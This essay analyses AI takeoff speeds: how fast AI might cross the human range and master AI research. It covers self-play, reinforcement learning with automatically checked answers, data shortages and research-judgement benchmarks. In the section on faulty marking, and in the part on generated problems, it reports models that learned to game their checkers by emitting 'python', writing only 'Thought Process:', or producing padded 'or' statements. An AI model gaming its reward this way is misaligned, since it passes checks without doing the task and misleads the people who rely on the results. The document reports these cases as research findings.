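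Korzekwa acknowledges that his evidence is weak, and he thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. His examples came mainly from a project to find sudden jumps in technology, which favored cases with clear measures of progress, so they probably overstate how common fast improvement is.

The first nuclear weapon was an exception to the rule that first versions are terrible. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks a multibillion-dollar AI project could likewise produce a first version that is already powerful. AI companies now have that much money, so there may not be a long period in which automated researchers exist but are too weak to matter.

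### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range is tiny. In 2008 he drew a scale of intelligence that included a mouse and a chimpanzee, with a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. People usually picture those two at opposite ends. All humans have brains of roughly the same size and design. An AI that rises steadily along Yudkowsky's scale would therefore spend a long time below humans and then pass nearly all of them at once.

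In a 2015 article, Grace answers a common argument of this kind, without naming Yudkowsky. She points out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better human players, and backgammon programs about two. She argues that if AI crosses the human range slowly in most narrow skills, a general AI will probably also take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, wouldn't make the overall change much faster.

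Grace also says she might be wrong because brains may gain more from extra size than chess programs gain from extra hardware. One standard deviation in human brain size is about 10%, so doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, which suggests a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. Grace estimates that this would add about 300 chess rating points, five to ten times what a chess program gains from doubling its hardware. She calls each step problematic but thinks the result is suggestive.

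The same 2,051 points can therefore be a wide range or a narrow one, depending on what is doing the thinking:

| What is playing | Points gained per tenfold increase | Width in orders of magnitude | Crossing time if computing power doubles every 2 years | Crossing time if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chess program, low estimate | 100 | 20.5 | 136 years | 21 years |
| Older chess program, high estimate | 200 | 10.3 | 68 years | 10 years |
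| Network that learns by self-play (Hex rate) | 500 | 4.1 | 27 years | 4 years |
| Human brain (Grace's estimate) | 1,000 | 2.1 | 14 years | 2 years |

The calculations in the table treat each rate as constant from 800 to 2851 and apply a rate measured in Hex to chess. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the rows differ so much that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall comparison.

Yudkowsky and Grace are also measuring different things. Chess players with nearly identical brains can be thousands of rating points apart, because a champion is better than a beginner mostly through years of practice. For AI research, the relevant range probably starts with someone who already has years of training, so it is narrower than the range from novice to champion. In chess, a professional is rated about 2200, so a program at that level has covered two thirds of the distance from a novice's rating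 to Kasparov's.

The record since 2015 has gone against Grace's forecast. She knew of few tasks on which AI had crossed the human range in years rather than decades, and the clearest cases were easy or narrow tasks. In mathematics and programming contests, language models have since gone from middling to better than the best humans in a few years. But that doesn't show Yudkowsky was right about the width of the human range, because a fast crossing can come from either a narrow range or fast growth in computing and algorithms.

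Multiplying the estimated growth rate by the time AI took to cross the human range gives the width of that range. At 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, the two-year crossing on the MATH test implies a width of about three orders of magnitude, and the three-and-a-half-year crossing in programming contests implies about five. The true widths may be larger, because developers aimed much of their reinforcement learning at these two subjects, so AI probably improved at them faster than average.

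### What this means for AI research

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI research is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, including AI research. He drew on how ability varies with brain size, how language models improve as they grow, and how long AI had taken to cross the human range in narrower tasks. His best guess was about four orders of magnitude, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

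Davidson's median estimate of the time this would take was about three years. His model was more complicated than $W/g$, because it let investment grow as AI became more useful and let AI do a growing share of the research. But the simple formula gives a similar answer with neither effect:

| Width of the gap (orders of magnitude) | If effective compute grows 26-fold a year | If training compute stops growing and methods improve sixfold a year |
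|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 4 | 2.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 8 | 5.6 years | 10.3 years |

The agreement with Davidson is partly luck, since he assumed different growth rates. Four orders of magnitude is also a guess about all cognitive work, and nobody has measured the gap for AI research alone. That gap could be wider than any in the table if the last few research skills are much harder than the rest.

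Effective compute may now be growing faster than the middle column assumes. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizons grow about tenfold a year. If ten times the effective compute makes the horizon four times as long, this requires effective compute to grow by about 1.6 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in two and a half years.

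The last column is probably too optimistic about what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Since his 2023 model, Davidson has turned to the case in which hardware stays fixed and only software improves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he notes that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. When developers discover such a method and then train bigger models with it, the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency count some of the gain from extra computing power as better software.

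He illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with $10^{25}$ operations and a better one a year later with $3 \times 10^{25}$. Matching the better model with the old methods would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the new methods look more than three times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only $10^{25}$ operations, the old methods could have matched the result with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, a gain of 2.5 times. In this example, crossing the human range with fixed computing power would take about 30% longer than the usual measure suggests.

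Davidson guesses that the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before computing power has grown much. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers years of growth, so its error could be larger. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at fixed computing power, which would show whether the error is small.

A lack of chips would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test them. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the shortage affects only the largest training runs or experiments too. Anthropic's record suggests that a company can keep improving its models for a while without much larger training runs, but Anthropic had plenty of computing power for everything else.

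Training compute can't keep growing 4.5-fold a year for very long. After five years, the largest training runs would use about 1,800 times as much computing power. Better chips could provide only a small part of that increase, so developers would also have to buy more chips or run them for longer. Ho and colleagues list slower growth in computing power as one of the main ways their forecast could fail. AI could cross a gap of one or two orders of magnitude before such a slowdown matters, but not a gap of eight.

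None of these calculations depends on AI doing any research. If human researchers and investors keep up the recent pace, AI could go from doing a fifth of AI research to doing all of it in about three years. Such a fast increase would be weak evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun, because we should expect it even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

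## Learning from answers that can be checked

Growth in effective compute can explain why AI crosses the human range quickly, but not why it keeps improving past the best human. A system that learns by imitating people should slow down near their level. It may do slightly better than they do by averaging out their mistakes, but none of its examples shows it how to do much better. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't have this limit, because the system learns from the results of its own attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes it as checking the result instead of demonstrating how to reach it.

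In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human experts' moves and the other by self-play. The network that learned from experts predicted their moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero's training repeated four steps:

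1. The network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, $p$. It also estimates who will win, $v$, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves with a high $p$, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The share of the search spent on each move becomes a new probability, $\pi$.
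3. The program uses $\pi$ to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$. The adjusted network then guides the next searches.

In the last step, the training algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

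Here $(z-v)^2$ is the error in predicting the winner. The sum over the legal moves $a$, including its minus sign, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, from growing too large, which makes it harder to memorise particular games.

The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network's first guess. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search. Training teaches the network to pick the moves found by the search without having to search for them, so the next search starts from better guesses. Silver and Hassabis (2017) note in *AlphaGo Zero* that each pass through the loop improves the program only a little. But these improvements can accumulate over millions of games, and they need not stop at the human level because the loop doesn't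 refer to human play.

The method also needed very little adjustment for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network trained for each. AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program after less than two hours of training, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight hours.

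### A self-improvement loop that slowed down

Self-play is already a self-improvement loop, but in AlphaGo Zero its gains slowed over time. A smaller version of the program went from random moves to beating a program with an Elo rating of 3,739 in 36 hours. The larger version took about 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, and the remaining 19 days of training added only about 330 points.

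We should expect this slowdown if Go resembles Hex, where Jones found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same number of rating points. A program training on a fixed set of chips would then gain about as much between day 10 and day 100 as between day 1 and day 10.

AlphaGo Zero partly fits what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, because a better network improves the search, and the search produces the examples that train the network. But people set the size of the network, the length of the search and the rule for learning from results, and the system could not change them.

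When DeepMind's researchers trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer network design added over 600 rating points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Each change added nearly twice as many points as the last 19 days of self-play. An AI that did AI research could make changes to the method like these.

### Language models and automatic marking

OpenAI disclosed little about the reinforcement learning behind o1. Four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

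DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program compared the final result of each with the known answer, or ran the code against tests, and ignored how the model had got there. The training algorithm then gave each answer a score relative to the other 15:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring a small reward for correct formatting. The standard deviation, std, measures how much the 16 rewards differ. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce the others.

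After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Its answers had become much longer, and it had started to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek's researchers point out that people often leave these steps out of the solutions they write down, so a model that imitates those solutions has little chance to learn the steps.

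### Why the first successes matter so much

If all 16 answers are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean and every score is zero. The model learns nothing from that question, and the same is true if all 16 are right. Suppose every question is equally hard and the model has a chance $q$ of getting each answer right. The share of questions that produce a usable signal is

$$s = 1 - (1-q)^{16} - q^{16}.$$

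| Chance of a right answer | Usable questions out of 1,000 | Attempts per usable question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 149 | 108 |
| 1 in 10 | 815 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 99 in 100 | 149 | 108 |

A model that tries each of 1,000 questions 16 times, and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, gets about 16 right answers and learns from only about 16 of the questions. If it succeeds once in 10 attempts, the same amount of computing produces about 1,600 right answers, and the model learns from about 815 questions, roughly fifty times as many.

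Learning also speeds up as a model improves, because a model that succeeds more often gets more signal. Suppose a round of training doubles the odds of success when every question is usable, and multiplies them by $2^s$ when only a share $s$ of the questions is usable. A model that starts at one success in 1,000 attempts takes about 84 rounds to reach a 1% success rate, another 11 to reach 10%, and seven more to pass 90%. The rule is invented, but it produces the familiar pattern in which a model fails for a long time, then barely works, and soon works very well.

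If the model never succeeds, though, more rounds don't help, and people have to get it to its first success some other way, usually with better pretraining. DeepSeek had already trained its base model on a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could produce plausible solutions from the start. OpenAI's models seem to fit the same pattern, since GPT-4o could already solve a few of the examination's problems before o1 solved most of them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss also do better after reinforcement learning.

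Go doesn't have this problem because every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. Self-play therefore gives a training signal from the first game.

Real questions aren't equally hard, so a model with a respectable average may still never solve many of them. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models 32 tries at each of about 14,000 maths problems. The weaker model never solved 47% of them, and the stronger 26%. Training each model only on the problems it had never solved helped little, if at all. The weaker model's average score on four other tests fell from 16.0% to 14.7%, and the stronger model's rose from 18.2% to 19.4%.

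Guo and colleagues then used the known answer to steer the first part of a failed attempt in the right direction, and had the model continue from there. When they also trained on the attempts that now succeeded, the scores rose to 18.1% and 22.6%. The method needs the answer in advance, so it can't help with an unsolved problem.

Imitation can also provide a start if the model imitates something better than itself. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a medium-sized model DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 examination. A model of the same size that learned from R1's solutions scored 72.6%.

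Developers can give partial credit for long tasks. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Complete successes were too rare for the agent to learn anything from them, so its developers gave each requirement its own automatic check. An attempt that met some requirements then scored higher than one that met none.

### Proof checkers and invented problems

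A final answer is easy to compare with an answer key, but most research mathematics consists of proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check every step of a proof automatically. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trying to prove statements in Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model first translated about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before solving the original.

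Other systems soon used Lean too. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one that solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate math competition, and two that solved all 12.

Generating problems automatically is a kind of self-play in which one model sets problems for another. It has been much less stable than self-play in Go, where an opponent can make the game harder only by playing better. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, rewarded a problem-setting model for writing problems that a second model could solve only some of the time. After a while, the problem-setter was writing long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". These earned the reward because the solver succeeded only some of the time, but they taught it little.

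Having a third model judge whether each problem was clear and relevant to a theorem the solver hadn't yet proved improved the results. On a set of about 3,300 theorems, a small model using this system proved more than a model nearly 100 times larger. The comparison favors the small model, which had up to 1,600 tries at each theorem over all of its training, while the large one had four.

The system also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never managed to prove. It had twice as many attempts, so some of the gain may have come from extra computing. Even so, its progress was flattening. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved, $R$, after $C$ attempts:

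$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting share, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ describe when and how quickly the curve rises. The estimated ceiling was 67.1%, about seven points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so if the fit is right, the remaining third would stay unproved however long the same procedure ran.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds the same kind of curve in ordinary reinforcement learning. Some changes to the method only help a model approach its performance ceiling faster, while others raise the ceiling, so a method that looks better early on can end up worse.

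Other attempts at self-play with language models stopped improving sooner. *J-Zero* (2026) reports that two earlier methods peaked in their second round and then got worse, while its own method was still improving in the tenth and final round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that collapse is the normal outcome unless developers filter the training data and tie the rewards to something outside the model.

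### When the marking goes wrong

Automatic checkers make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites four configurations of common maths checkers that accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers written in a different form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Code tests more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of a sample of real software faults, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The proof checker Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that someone translated the problem into Lean correctly.

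Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm. If a checker accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on MATH problems rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the marks were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so tolerance for wrong marks varies between models.

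A checker's mistakes are far more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. In a test with simple arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a sound checker. In another case, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began as if they were about to reason carefully. After a model trained with this judge, 94% of its answers contained only the words "Thought Process:".

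A checker also has to be fast. DeepSeek's model produced 8,192 answers at a time and learned from them before producing more, and its training took about 650 of these rounds. If marking each round had taken an hour, the run would have waited 27 days for results, however many computers DeepSeek had, and if it had taken a week, the wait would have been twelve and a half years. Developers can reduce the wait by continuing to train before the results arrive, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests were slow, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

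### Whether the gains spread to other tasks

Many tasks have no good checker. That would hardly matter if training on mathematics made a model better at everything, but the evidence so far is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at everything else.

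Cheng and colleagues think this happens because training mainly changes which of a model's existing strategies it uses most. For one programming question, Qwen's 16 answers used three strategies before training, and all 16 used the same one afterwards. This helps on tasks where the most-used strategy works and hurts on tasks that need another.

Training on answers that can be checked can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. After training, models usually solved more maths problems on the first try but fewer when they had 1,024 tries. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen had not trained on, where Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

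Reinforcement learning can make a model superhuman even if it tends to favor strategies the model already has, as long as training can keep finding and combining useful steps that were previously rare. For example, a Go program that moves at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game. AlphaGo Zero's training only made good moves more likely, and that was enough to make it superhuman. Some people therefore go too far when they infer from results like these that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could already do.

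DeepSeek's results show that gains from reinforcement learning can spread unevenly. One stage of training, aimed at reasoning, raised an intermediate version of R1 from 59% to 74% on the mathematics examination, but only from 50% to 56% on a test of general helpfulness. The last stage, which also rewarded answers people would prefer, raised the helpfulness score from 62% to 88%. An earlier version, trained only on checkable tasks, sometimes mixed Chinese and English within an answer because the reward did not discourage it.

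Cheng and colleagues used fairly small models and only 200 training steps. The largest companies train on a much wider variety of tasks, which may make the gains spread further. METR found that models were improving on messier software tasks about as fast as on tidy ones. But companies can train on messy tasks directly, so this doesn't show that the gains spread from mathematics.

### The shortage of good practice tasks

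The less that gains on one task carry over to others, the more practice tasks developers need, each with its own reliable checker. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of openly available models, says further progress requires both such tasks and capable models to train.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how hard it can be to make training tasks with checkable answers. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these tasks for leading AI companies. To train models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, his company needs people who are very good at designing such attacks, and the number it can hire is limited. He warns that making tasks too quickly produces "slop".

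Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the shortage will slow an intelligence explosion. Much of what people know about running large computing clusters or manufacturing chips isn't written down. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail.

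Davidson is more optimistic. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a learning method that needs far less data than today's must be possible, and he expects automated researchers to find one fairly quickly. AI companies also now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and he thinks market demand will lead to a solution to the shortage.

The teenager's 20 hours of practice come after some 16 years of learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks. It still shows that a learner with enough general experience can pick up a new skill from very little practice. Reed's argument is strongest for skills such as chipmaking, where the knowledge is in people's heads and each attempt takes months. It is weaker for mathematics and much of programming, where AI can write its own practice problems and a computer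 can check the answers in seconds.

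## Whether AI research is the kind of task AI masters quickly

AI research is somewhere between mathematics and chipmaking in how easily its results can be checked. Much of it is programming, which a computer can check in seconds, but the largest experiments take months and can cost more than $100 million. If the programming matters most, AI should master research about as quickly as it mastered mathematics.

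### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel thinks AI will master AI research quickly. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because AI had gone in about three years from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

In mathematics, AI does best on well-defined problems that can be solved with enormous persistence and a knowledge of many neighbouring fields. Patel thinks most advances in AI come from the same kind of work. His example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. By then many people had noticed that attention, which lets a network draw on any earlier part of a text, made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across longer passages. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues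 that someone could have combined these ideas two years earlier.

It was harder in 2015 than it is in hindsight to see which pieces belonged together, because there were many other promising combinations and testing each one took time and chips. But an AI that had read every paper and could keep trying combinations without tiring might well have found this one.

Patel also thinks the people who pay for AI research want something different from what mathematicians want. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so settling thousands of minor conjectures would do little for them unless it led to new ideas. An AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it will use one that works even if nobody understands why. Deep learning has advanced a great deal in 15 years without much new theory, so testing thousands of minor changes to a training recipe could be enormously valuable.

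### Ord's objection

In August 2026, shortly before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that people were writing off human mathematicians too soon. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation. Machines took over that work and later most algebra, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting things. Ord expects the same to happen with proof. He places asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof.

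Even a perfect theorem-prover would need someone to choose the theorems. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so a machine that spent a microsecond on each would never get to most of the interesting ones. Ord quantifies the value of a good question by noting that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that answers it, except for one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, whoever asked the question supplied 299 of them.

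That calculation measures how many alternatives someone ruled out, not how hard the work was. By that measure, Pierre de Fermat supplied all but one bit of his last theorem when he stated it in about 1637. The remaining bit was whether the theorem was true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to settle it.

New fields are better evidence for Ord's view. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and four-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. It can also take a very long time to find out whether a new idea was good. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, has a chapter on conceptual breakthroughs that take a century to verify.

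Ord acknowledges that AI may soon learn to do all this, but argues that there is very little evidence either way because nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking. Without such a test, developers also have no reward to use in reinforcement learning.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of these abilities, so a system can do very important work without them. He thinks AI research needs them even less, because everyone already knows the main question is how to get a more capable model out of the same chips.

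Cindy Wu objects that someone has to define a score before a system can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building AI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat on. Patel answers in a later discussion that good measures already exist. The simplest is pretraining loss on text that the model has never seen. He also suggests measuring how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

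Pretraining loss is easy to measure and hard to fake, but the most important new method of 2024, the reasoning training behind o1, barely changed it. A system told only to reduce the loss would have had no reason to invent that method. Mathematics scores showed the gain at once, so Patel is right that a suitable measure existed, but people still had to decide to focus on it.

Patel doesn't expect a lack of data to hold automated researchers back either. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mostly through better filtering and the addition of text written by models. A machine-learning researcher can do both without help from experts in other fields. But the comparison covers only pretraining, while the shortage of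 specialists that McIntyre and Reed describe affects practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

### How cheaply anyone can check each part of the work

Someone who works on language models might spend a day writing code, a week finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and ten minutes deciding what to try next. It is much easier to tell whether some of this work was good than the rest:

| Part of the work | How to check it | Rough cost of one check |
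|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Run it against tests | Seconds to hours |
| Debugging | See whether the fault goes away | Seconds to days |
| Running and monitoring experiments | See whether the run finishes and whether each alarm was a real fault | Hours to weeks |
| Choosing experiments on a given problem | Compare the result with what others achieve using the same computing power | A whole project, done several times |
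| Judging a result | Repeat the experiment, then try it at a larger size | Several times the cost of the experiment |
| Inventing a method | Train models with and without it | Hours at small size, months at full size |
| Choosing the problem | Wait to see what comes of it | Years |

Coding and debugging are close to mathematics with a proof checker. At the other end, choosing a problem is much like Ord's example of choosing a question. Patel's argument depends mostly on inventing methods. Checking a new method takes little compute only if a small experiment predicts the result of a large one.

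### Why a small gain can vanish in a large model

An experiment on a new training method might take 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, if each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. That is more than a million times as much computation as the experiment.

A model's avoidable error usually falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows:

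$$E = aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power, $a$ is the error at the size of the small experiment, and $b$ sets how fast the error falls. Suppose the usual recipe has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.05$, and someone finds a new one with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.045$:

| Size of the run | Error with the usual recipe | Error with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.510 |

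The new recipe beats the usual one by 5% in the small experiment but does nearly 2% worse in the full-size run, where the usual recipe could have reached the same error with 30% less computing power. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 70 million chip-hours costs about $175 million, so choosing the new recipe because of the small experiment would waste about $50 million. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Davidson points out that many methods help large runs more than small ones, and a laboratory that tests only small models would discard those methods.

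Researchers can guard against both mistakes by trying a method at several model sizes and seeing how the gain changes, but this takes much more compute. OpenRSI, a project building research tests for AI agents, has a sample task that uses a series of model sizes and takes 18,432 H100-hours per run. Another of its tasks takes 20,864.

Small experiments are also noisy. The same recipe gives a slightly different score each time, depending on the random numbers the network starts from. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of one point, and an AI tries 100 changes that do nothing. The best of them will still look about 2.5 points better than average. If an AI runs far more experiments than a person could, it will also make far more false discoveries, unless it repeats the promising experiments.

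Mathematicians can often catch a mistake by reading the argument. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A false belief about how to train large models can last much longer, since only a few companies can afford the training run that would disprove it.

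### How often agents finish real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how often an agent finished a task without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
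|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting curves like METR's to these four numbers suggests that the length of task agents can handle doubled about twice in seven months, which is close to the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks.

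But the same rough fit puts the October time horizon at only a little over two hours, while the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Much of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers to the code, who can take many times as long as the people who maintain it. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, the two results agree fairly well.

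OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If the researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks, the success rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. The researchers may also have started choosing more ambitious tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That is surprising if AI is best at tasks a computer can check, because code is easy to test. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder. AI can improve more easily at a task that is easy to check, but it isn't necessarily good at that task yet.

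The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed were less impressed by the agents' judgement, and according to The Rundown AI they complained of "AI slop".

### Choosing experiments

It is hard to tell whether an AI has good research judgement if it also has to write the code, because even a good idea fails when the code has a bug. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests judgement separately from coding. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The first AI then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

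The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and protecting a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies and universities, and paid them to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits as the models. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

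The main measure is how much chip time the AI saves:

$$m = \frac{\text{chip-hours the human needed}}{\text{chip-hours the AI needed}}$$

Both figures are the time taken to reach the same score, which is the worse of the two final scores. If the best human attempt ends after 40 hours with a score that the AI reached after 20, $m$ is 2.

| Model | Efficiency compared with the best human attempt |
|---|---|
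| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 |

The figure for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. The trend is more reliable. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

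The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of speeding up. One likely reason for the difference is that progress on a task slows towards the end. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, an AI that ends up only slightly ahead may have matched the expert's final score in half the time. So although Opus 5.5 gets to an expert's result in less than half the chip time, its own final result may be only a little better.

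It also only had to beat the best of about three people on each task. The world's best person at choosing training data might well have done better than the experts who took that task.

The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the person first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds. This wastes a little time on a task with a clean score, but a laboratory that bases a large training run on a lucky result could lose months.

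Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The best submissions mostly combined known methods, and some altered one. The human experts' submissions had no truly new component either, as 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% altered one. At least for projects of this size, Patel seems to be right that good AI research consists largely of combining ideas that already exist.

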